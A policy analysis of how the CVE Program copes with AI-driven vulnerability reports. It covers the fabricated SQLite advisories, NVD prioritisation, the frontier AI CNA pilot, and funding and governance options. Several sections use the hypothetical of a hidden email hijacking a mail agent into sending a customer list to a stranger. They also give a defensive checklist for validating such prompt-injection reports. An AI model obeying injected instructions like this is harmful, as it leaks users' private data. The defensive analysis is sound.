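On 30 July, the CVE Program held a four-hour online forum on AI-enabled discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In live polls, 49% of participants said they worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVEs. Respondents strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload, but were divided on whether automation had reduced manual work. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who reported little relief.

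In written comments, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. Several said that obviously bad AI-written reports were disappearing, and that incorrect ones now looked professional and so took longer to reject. A smaller group had seen no meaningful change.

Attendees were self-selected, and people struggling with reports had the most reason to attend. The facilitators called the polling a beta test and planned a broader survey. The results are good evidence that many people who handle reports feel overloaded, but not of how common this is across the field.

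Speakers disagreed about whether the volume is a crisis. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system and that a longer list partly shows that people are getting better at finding and recording flaws. He said that only a small fraction of CVEs need urgent action and that talk of an apocalypse leads to bad decisions. Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which have to judge incomplete reports about abandoned projects and products that no other CNA covers. Maintainers' representatives described similar pressure, according to the CVE Program's notes.

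Gamblin is probably right about the danger to a typical company, which never has to deal with most of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue. But someone still has to check each report before it gets an identifier, and that work grows with the number of reports.

### How invented flaws got into the list

On the day of the forum, the security company JFrog showed what can happen when nobody does that work. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined 55 advisories from a new GitHub account, many of them about the widely used database SQLite, and concluded that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, refers to all 55 advisories as CVEs, although only some had published CVE records.

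JFrog tested six of the SQLite reports by reading the source code and running the supplied attacks on clean copies of the software. None of the attacks worked. One report placed the flaw in a function that didn't exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, but the detector's results are much weaker evidence, since people also use AI to write up real flaws.

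| Stage | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Submission | MITRE's public form didn't verify the sender's identity or require a working demonstration |
| Assignment | MITRE assigned the IDs without contacting SQLite's developers |
| Scoring | The NVD listed two of the six flaws at 9.8, and CISA's additions to the records agreed that the flaws were critical |
| Redistribution | The Dutch cybersecurity centre repeated an alert, and Red Hat scored one flaw 10.0, then 7.6, when it should have had no score |
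| Correction | SQLite's creator complained that MITRE demanded far more evidence to remove a record than to publish one |

*« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the Dutch alert, and *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) contains the complaint. MITRE apparently rejected the whole batch on 31 July. If the one real bug had an ID, MITRE may have rejected that ID too.

MITRE was acting as an ordinary CNA for software it doesn't produce. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that most CNAs in that position work on the honour system because they lack the money, software or details to verify each report. That explains why MITRE didn't reproduce the attacks, but it should still have emailed the developers, who could have told it that the reports were false.

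Berger partly blames the NVD for the failure, saying its analysts used to validate incoming CVEs. This probably overstates what the NVD did. In its published process, analysts use public references to add a weakness type, a severity score and a list of affected products. The process doesn't include reproducing the flaw. NVD entries for three of the six invented flaws even listed a precise SQLite version.

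The check that worked was simply comparing the report with the software. Nair (2026) opened an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker for one of the flaws on the morning of 28 July. Less than five hours later, a reviewer who had made that comparison closed the entry and called the report "completely bogus".

A false report about an agent could be harder to expose. If the report concerns ordinary code, as in Amazon's Strands tools, a reviewer can look for the function it names. But a report that a hidden email hijacked MailClerk might contain only the email and a transcript, which a language model could easily invent. A failed test wouldn't prove the report false either, since a real attack may work only some of the time.

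### What the NVD no longer checks

Until April 2026, the NVD aimed to analyse every CVE. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that the NVD would still list them all but would add details only to those in its priority groups. In 2025, the NVD had added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. The same number would be only 38% of the CVEs published in 2026 by 5 December.

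NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA had already supplied one, and set aside its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE, but NIST promises to do it only as resources allow.

A flaw in an agent product can be a priority only if attackers are already exploiting it, the federal government uses the product, or the product counts as critical software. The definition of critical software, from a 2021 executive order, covers software that has at least one of several attributes or directly depends on a component that has one. According to the NVD, these attributes include elevated privileges, direct access to networking or computing resources, and control over access to data.

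| Product | Case for treating it as critical software | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strands Agents Tools | Runs code on the host machine | Probably a priority |
| An MCP server with a privileged account on a company database | Controls access to data | Probably a priority |
| Context7, which supplies documentation through MCP | Has little privileged access of its own | Probably not a priority |
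| MailClerk | Reads private files and sends mail | Unclear, unless a federal agency uses it |

The priorities therefore don't exclude agent frameworks and MCP servers as a class. But almost any modern program has direct access to a network, so if the NVD applied the definition literally, it would be analysing nearly everything again. Its analysts presumably read the definition more narrowly and would probably leave out a little-known MCP server with no reported attacks.

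The flaw would still have a CVE ID, but the NVD might not add the machine-readable product list that many scanners use, so the supplier should provide exact product names and versions itself. This matters even more when the CNA is MITRE, which often enters only "n/a" for the affected product, according to a commenter on Hipp's post.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The CVE Program has designed a trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software and want to assign CVE IDs themselves. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* adds requirements for participants on top of the normal CNA rules.

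Each finding needs reproducible evidence and human validation. Participants must also name the type of weakness, link to the product's repository or download, and check the severity where practical. Requiring reproducible evidence would have stopped the invented SQLite flaws, since none of the attacks JFrog ran worked.

The rule doesn't specify who should do the validation, which is already a bottleneck. Outside security companies reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. If that rate held for the rest, about 2,200 of the total would be false. More than half of the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers had not been through this outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

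Participating AI companies must also defer to the supplier's CNA. They cannot assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA, and if the product's security policy names another CNA, they must try to work with that one first. This defers to the people who know the product best, but it also leaves the supplier's exclusions in place. If Anthropic found a flaw in a hosted OpenAI agent, OpenAI would decide whether to assign an ID, and under its usual policy it would not assign one.

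If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA. After 72 hours, the AI company can assign an ID and publish the record if no other CNA has done so. SQLite's creator has said he doesn't want the extra work of becoming a CNA. Under these rules, an AI company would at least have to contact SQLite before publishing a record.

However, three days gives a volunteer little time. To Anthropic's knowledge, only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported had a fix by November. Publishing every record after 72 hours would expose many unpatched flaws, so the pilot has to rely heavily on its separate requirement to minimise such exposure.

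Participants also shouldn't assign an ID when an attack works only on an unsupported installation or has no real security relevance. For agents, this could exclude an attack that works only if the user has ignored the supplier's advice and turned off every safeguard.

The pilot runs for six months, followed by a formal review of its results, risks, workload and value to users of CVE records. The programme may then continue, change, expand or end the pilot. The published terms set no numerical targets, such as a maximum share of rejected records, so it could be hard to agree on whether the pilot has worked.

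### What the Board discussed in August

On 5 August, the CVE Board confirmed that the pilot leaves the rules for existing CNAs unchanged. It also discussed a CNA that had put several vulnerabilities into one record to cope with the volume. Participants generally preferred to keep one record per vulnerability, because security tools need to track each flaw separately. For example, a customer who had patched one of MailClerk's flaws couldn't use a combined record to show that another was still open.

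On 19 August, the CVE Board discussed scope, duplicate findings, disclosure and credit. It asked for a small group to review these questions and either recommend changes or confirm that none were needed. The minutes don't record the arguments, but duplicates and credit are clearly connected. Two companies' models might find the same flaw in MailClerk a day apart, after MailClerk's supplier had already found it internally. The flaw would need only one ID, but all three might want credit for finding it.

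### Which AI companies are CNAs

In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said AI companies should be better represented in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Microsoft, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, which all develop models, were already CNAs, and several specialist AI companies now are too.

| Company | Scope |
| --- | --- |
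| OpenAI | Its own products and services, with the exclusions described earlier |
| Anthropic | Since 28 July 2026: software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes |
| AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix flaws | Since 22 July 2026: its own products. Since 26 August: also other suppliers' software that no other CNA covers |

These scopes come from OpenAI's policy, Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), AISLE (2026) and ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA* (2026). Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's scope covers flaws that its models find in other companies' software. AISLE's does, so an AI company can get that role without the pilot.

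OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide whether flaws in their own agents get CVE IDs. They know those agents best, but they also have an interest in having few flaws listed.

### Checks on a reported agent vulnerability

An intake team can reject many bad reports cheaply before it tries to reproduce anything. For the hidden email that hijacks MailClerk, a sensible order would be:

1. Confirm that the product version, tools and settings in the report exist. If the report cites code, look up the functions and line numbers. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether such references exist.
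2. Ask for the date, the model version, the agent's permissions and the full transcript. MailClerk's supplier can look for the same session in its own logs. If the logs are complete, an invented session won't be there.
3. Run the attack on an isolated copy with dummy files. Reading the demonstration code isn't enough, because fake AI-written demonstrations are now common for prominent flaws, as Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports. An attack that works one time in ten needs about 29 trials.
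4. Run the same task equally often without the hostile text. If MailClerk still sends the customer list to a stranger, the email isn't the cause.
5. To judge whether the report qualifies for an ID, establish what the attacker gains that they shouldn't have, such as another person's files.
6. Search for duplicates by comparing the fixes that would be needed. Attackers can word the same injection in countless ways, so comparing the texts would miss many duplicates.
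7. Rate each CVSS metric separately and ignore the total in the report, which the reporter's model may have inflated.
8. Contact the supplier and find out which CNA is responsible before publishing anything.

If the attack never works, the team should ask for more evidence before calling the report false, unless an earlier check has already shown that the report is false. If a published record is wrong, the supplier should be able to get it withdrawn with the same kind of evidence that would have prevented its publication, such as proof that the function doesn't exist.

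Teams with hundreds of reports will probably use a model to sort them. Since a report could hijack that model, the model should have no access to credentials, unpublished reports or tools that can change a record.

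## Who runs and pays for the catalogue

Checking reports takes staff, and the CVE Program's central staff depend on a contract with the United States government, the programme's only funder since 1999. The CNAs, which assign most IDs, use their own employees. Anyone planning a catalogue of agent vulnerabilities has to decide whether to rely on the same arrangement or build another.

### Who can decide what

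| Body | Role | Limit on its power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Funds the programme, runs one of its two top-level Roots and holds three of the 24 Board seats | Can't appoint the other Board members |
| MITRE | Acts as secretariat, runs the database and website, and runs the other top-level Root | Depends on CISA's money |
| The Board | Has 21 full members and three liaisons, and votes on the rules | Can't direct MITRE's daily work |
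| Roots | Recruit and oversee groups of CNAs, and hear disputes | Each covers only its own group |
| CNAs, more than 530 | Assign IDs and publish records | Each works within a stated scope |

Rule changes go through the CVE Board. In September 2026, after discussing CNAs that put several vulnerabilities into one record, the Board planned to require a separate ID for each vulnerability. The Board and the secretariat would find every relevant provision and replace "should" with "must". The secretariat would then hold a one-week Board vote and publish the new rules. The Board also asked for a formal procedure for dealing with CNAs that break the rules, which suggests the programme had none. The procedure would start with a notice and retraining and could end with removal from the programme.

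The Board has less control over operations, where MITRE has the final say, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Tod Beardsley, a Board member since 2017, writes on the website of the security company runZero that he is "desperate for some actual board authority". He wants the Board to be able to make MITRE update the CVE website and to demand better descriptions and machine-readable data. If the Board voted to require the model's name in every agent record, it might still have to wait a long time for MITRE to change the record format.

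Disputes go to the Roots. In a case that the CVE Board reviewed in January 2026, a supplier's CNA did not consider a flaw reported by a researcher to be a vulnerability. A second CNA agreed with the researcher and took the dispute to MITRE's top-level Root, which set up an email thread between the two CNAs. The second CNA eventually published the record. The process worked, but Board members called such email threads inefficient and hard to scale, and several wanted a shared system for tracking disputes.

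They also clarified that the 72 hours for assigning an ID begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. So while a flaw is still secret, MailClerk's supplier could spend a month deciding whether obeying a hidden email counts as a vulnerability. Such delays seem more likely for agents than for ordinary software because the programme has published little guidance on prompt injection.

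A complaint about MITRE's own decisions is more awkward to handle. In the SQLite case, MITRE both assigned the IDs and decided whether to withdraw them. Letting a different Root hear such appeals would be fairer.

The Board may also need more members who know how agents work. In September it had members from Microsoft, GitHub, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in August that the pilot for frontier AI companies might require AI expertise in the programme's leadership, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

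### The funding scare of April 2025

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding for CVE was about to expire. For about a day, security teams around the world expected the programme to shut down. The Record reported that federal documents showed a contract worth $57.8 million with an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA took up the option at the last minute, giving the programme another 11 months.

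CISA and MITRE described the problem differently. Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding". On either account, a delay at one agency threatened a list that security teams use worldwide, and no other organisation was ready to take over.

The $57.8 million is a poor estimate of what the CVE list costs. It is the value of a whole contract, not an annual budget, and it probably paid for other work too, since Barsoum spoke of keeping "the Programs" running. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the annual operating budget is not public.

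CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. In January 2026, the Board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. Pete Allor, a Board member, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had protected funding. That is an improvement, but CISA and MITRE have not published the new contract's value or end date, and MITRE has refused a Board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections. So outsiders can't tell whether it allows for a year in which the number of CVE records more than doubled.

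CISA, the sponsor, is also less stable than the contract. By March, it had been through budget and staff cuts and had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reports that Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CVE, planned to start a new job in November.

### CISA's plans for better records

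Five months after the scare, CISA (2025) published its vision for the programme. It said CVE had been in a "Growth Era" of recruiting CNAs and should now enter a "Quality Era". The document lists six lines of work:

- broader representation on the Board, including other governments, researchers and open-source developers
- continued US government funding, while CISA evaluates other sources of money
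- faster modernisation of the programme's software
- more openness about decisions and performance
- minimum standards for records
- better service from the CNAs of last resort.

CISA reported that in August 2025, 79.9% of the CNAs that had published a record in the previous six months included severity scores and weakness types, up 9.4 percentage points in a year. But this figure gives a CNA with one record the same weight as one with thousands, and it doesn't measure whether the scores or weakness types were correct.

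In the document, CISA argues strongly against privatising CVE. It thinks a company-run CVE would disclose less, because software companies have to choose between warning customers and protecting their reputations. It also warns that other models of ownership could become dependent on their largest contributors. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, goes further and says there can be no national cyber defence without a government-led system.

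CISA is right about the conflict of interest, which already affects suppliers that decide whether their own agents' flaws get IDs. This is a reason to keep suppliers from controlling the catalogue, but it doesn't show that a single government has to control it, and CISA is defending its own role. Government ownership also has a neutrality problem. A source close to the programme told CSO Online that some Europeans don't want to send technical data to a system funded by the US government.

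In September 2026, CISA followed the vision with a white paper, *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. It divides quality into four areas and suggests ways to measure each (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The last column below, which is not part of CISA's plan, applies each area to agents.

| Area | Possible measures | A useful test for agents |
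| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Speed of decisions; conflicts of interest found and resolved | How soon the programme publishes its guidance on prompt injection |
| Participation | Number and variety of active CNAs | Whether makers of agent frameworks and MCP servers join |
| Data infrastructure | Time online; performance of the programme's data services | Whether the record format gains fields for the model and permissions |
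| Record content | Share of records that meet set criteria; how often they need correcting | Share of agent records that give the model version and number of trials |

The white paper sets no targets or deadlines. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck as saying that the programme could already measure many of these things but doesn't share the results publicly. Publishing today's figures would be an easy first step, and without them nobody will be able to tell whether the plan has worked.

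The measure of corrections could also mislead, because a programme that made corrections difficult would have few of them. Counting complaints and recording how long each took to resolve would make the figure more informative.

Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, objects that the paper doesn't address what he considers CVE's biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. The problem is probably worse for agents, because a scanner should ideally recognise the model as well as the product.

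### A proposal to put CVE into law

Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to give the programme a legal basis through an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would have put CISA formally in charge and required CISA and NIST to write a ten-year modernisation plan for CVE and the NVD. Under it, Congress could also have provided money that did not expire at the end of a financial year.

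A new 15-member Board would have replaced the current one. CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots would have held up to seven permanent seats. CISA's director would have appointed the other members, with at least five at first coming from the existing Board. The director could have removed these members only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty.

The amendment did not get a floor vote in July because the House Rules Committee did not select it. Cerkovnik welcomed the idea of defining the programme's importance in law but warned that detailed rules could make the programme harder to adapt. For example, rigid rules on Board membership could make it difficult to add people with AI expertise.

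Beardsley liked much of the amendment, partly because it would give the Board real authority. His main worry was that explicit US control might lead other countries to start their own numbering systems, though he noted that these countries cooperate happily with NASA, so they might not. The amendment would have let CISA accept voluntary foreign money and services, so other countries could have shared the cost of CVE while it stayed in the US government.

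### Other possible owners

During the scare, several Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would reduce the programme's reliance on one government, as eSecurity Planet reported. The best argument for the Foundation is that a lost grant or a political dispute in one country would not stop the whole programme. The Foundation also had people with years of experience running CVE. Even the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that strongly supports CVE, was concerned about the programme's heavy reliance on US oversight and money.

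The Foundation has not shown that it could pay for the work. A commentator on Energy Central believed it had enough commitments to support a much larger contract for MITRE, but gave no amount. Allor, one of the Foundation's founders, said in March that it was reassessing its plans now that CISA's funding looked secure. The Foundation is still useful as a possible successor, but it would need money and access to the programme's systems before a crisis.

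The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes turning CVE into a Global Vulnerability Catalog funded by governments, charities and industry, with foreign governments represented in its leadership. The catalogue would only issue identifiers and maintain the basic records. Each country or region could add its own services, such as severity scores or advice for hospitals. Existing CVE IDs would carry over.

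This division of labour is the plan's best feature. Everyone needs to use the same name for the MailClerk flaw, but a US agency and a French hospital don't need the same advice about it. The Institute also wants the catalogue to reject records with missing or badly formatted data. That would be a good way to require a model version in each record, if the field also accepted "unknown", since a CNA may not be able to find out the version.

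The transition is the difficult part. The Institute wants the White House to lead talks with other governments and Congress to commit to a successor. CISA, which would have to give up control, has argued publicly against alternative stewards. Shared funding also needs a rule for what happens when a contributor stops paying, or the catalogue could replace one large funding risk with several smaller ones.

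CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, launched GCVE during the same crisis. The Stack describes it as a decentralised approach to identifying vulnerabilities. Organisations in a decentralised system can issue identifiers without depending on a central operator such as MITRE, so the failure of one doesn't stop the others. The drawback is more duplicates. If two organisations numbered the same MailClerk flaw, a scanner would need a record that both numbers refer to it. GCVE therefore makes more sense as a backup for CVE than as a replacement.

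The European Union has mostly built on CVE. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025. It now wants to become a top-level Root, like CISA and MITRE. European organisations make up about a fifth of all CNAs. ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, which relies on CVE IDs, so a European company can use it without learning a second numbering system.

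Europe could still move away from CVE. CSO Online reported early talks about amending the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages. Giving ENISA a larger role in CVE is probably the best way to avoid that. It would also give the programme a second government agency with experience overseeing CNAs, although ENISA would still need MITRE's database or a copy of it.

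| Owner | Best argument | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA, as now | Protected funding and more than 26 years of continuous service | One government can still withdraw support, under a contract nobody outside can read |
| CVE Foundation | Several funders, and leaders who know the programme | No published budget |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | Shared control of a narrow, essential service | Needs agreement between governments, including the one that now has control |
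| GCVE | No single point of failure | More duplicate identifiers |
| CVE with ENISA as a top-level Root | Adds a second strong public body without changing the IDs | The central systems still depend on MITRE and US money |

The last arrangement seems the most realistic improvement. It would be stronger if CISA published the contract's value and end date, and the programme agreed in advance who would keep the database running in an emergency.

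The NVD belongs to NIST, so it is under separate review. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on modernising it, including how it supports risk assessment and the development of fixes (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). The Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute replied jointly. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, meant to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, not just the NVD. A broad approach makes sense because an NVD analyst can't add a reliable list of affected agents if the CNA never found out which versions were vulnerable.

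### Where agent vulnerabilities could go

CVE could have a section for agent vulnerabilities, where an authorised organisation adds agent-specific details to ordinary records. The vulnerabilities could instead go in a separate catalogue that links to CVE, and AVID might provide this if it had more funding. Or the industry could run an exchange like the proposed SAFE, which would mainly handle confidential reports between companies.

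| | Section within CVE | Separate catalogue linked to CVE | Industry-run exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | CISA, unless it accepts other contributors | Grants or sponsors, with no guaranteed income | Members' fees |
| Neutrality | Fairly good, though suppliers judge their own products first | Depends on the host: a non-profit is a better choice than a company selling a scanner | Weak, because members would oversee reports about themselves |
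| Scope | Flaws in products, but few jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and recurring model failures as well | Incidents, near misses and flaws without a fix |
| Speed | Slow to change its rules | Quick to start, slower to win users | Quick warnings, but only for members |
| International acceptance | High, despite unease about US control | Low at first | Uncertain, especially if governments are only observers |
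| If the host stops | Old records survive in copies, but new IDs and disputes stall | Links and updates fail unless a successor takes over | Confidential reports may disappear or pass to someone the reporters don't trust |

The CVE section would reach the most people because scanners and suppliers already use CVE IDs, but its weakness is slow progress. For example, the AI working group's playbook had apparently still not appeared after more than two years. AVID grew much faster after its relaunch, but it had no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability.

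None of the three has a published budget for this work, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If 1,000 agent flaws a year need specialist attention and each takes one working day, including repeated trials, the work would require about 4.5 full-time specialists at 220 working days each. Five specialists at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year.

| Option | Illustrative staff | Annual cost at $200,000 each | Rules it needs first |
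| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section within CVE | Five specialists, using CVE's existing systems | $1 million | Guidance on prompt injection, standard fields for agents, and a way to challenge the specialists' additions |
| Separate catalogue | The same five, plus three for software, intake and disputes | $1.6 million | A definition of an AI vulnerability, and a ban on issuing a second ID when a CVE ID exists |
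| Industry-run exchange | Five analysts to keep one on duty at all hours, plus three for legal work, secure systems and management | $1.6 million | Confidentiality terms, admission of non-members in emergencies, and a duty to publish lessons |

These figures leave out computing costs and would change a lot with the workload. At two days per flaw, the CVE section would need nine or ten specialists and cost about $2 million. Even then, a group of governments or large companies could afford the work. If 120 companies shared the cost of the exchange equally, each would pay about $13,000 a year. In practice a few large members would probably pay much more, so the exchange would need to limit any one member's share to keep some independence.

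The section within CVE is the best place to start for flaws in agent products, and it costs the least in this example. CISA could pay for a small pilot, and ENISA or another public body could contribute specialists. Companies could also lend experts, as long as those experts didn't assess their own employers' products.

A separate catalogue is still worth funding for the failures that CVE excludes. The exchange would serve companies that want to warn others about an attack weeks before they can publish anything. Its members should request CVE IDs for any product flaws they find, or the public list would become less complete as the exchange improved.

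Each host should also plan for its own closure. During the 2025 scare, VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE IDs so that it could keep assigning them if the central system failed. Reserved IDs could keep numbering going for a while, but someone would still have to maintain the database and settle disputes. The host of a public catalogue could let other organisations keep complete copies and could name a successor in advance. An exchange can't share confidential reports as freely, so its members would have to agree at the start who would receive the reports and which ones the exchange would destroy if it closed.
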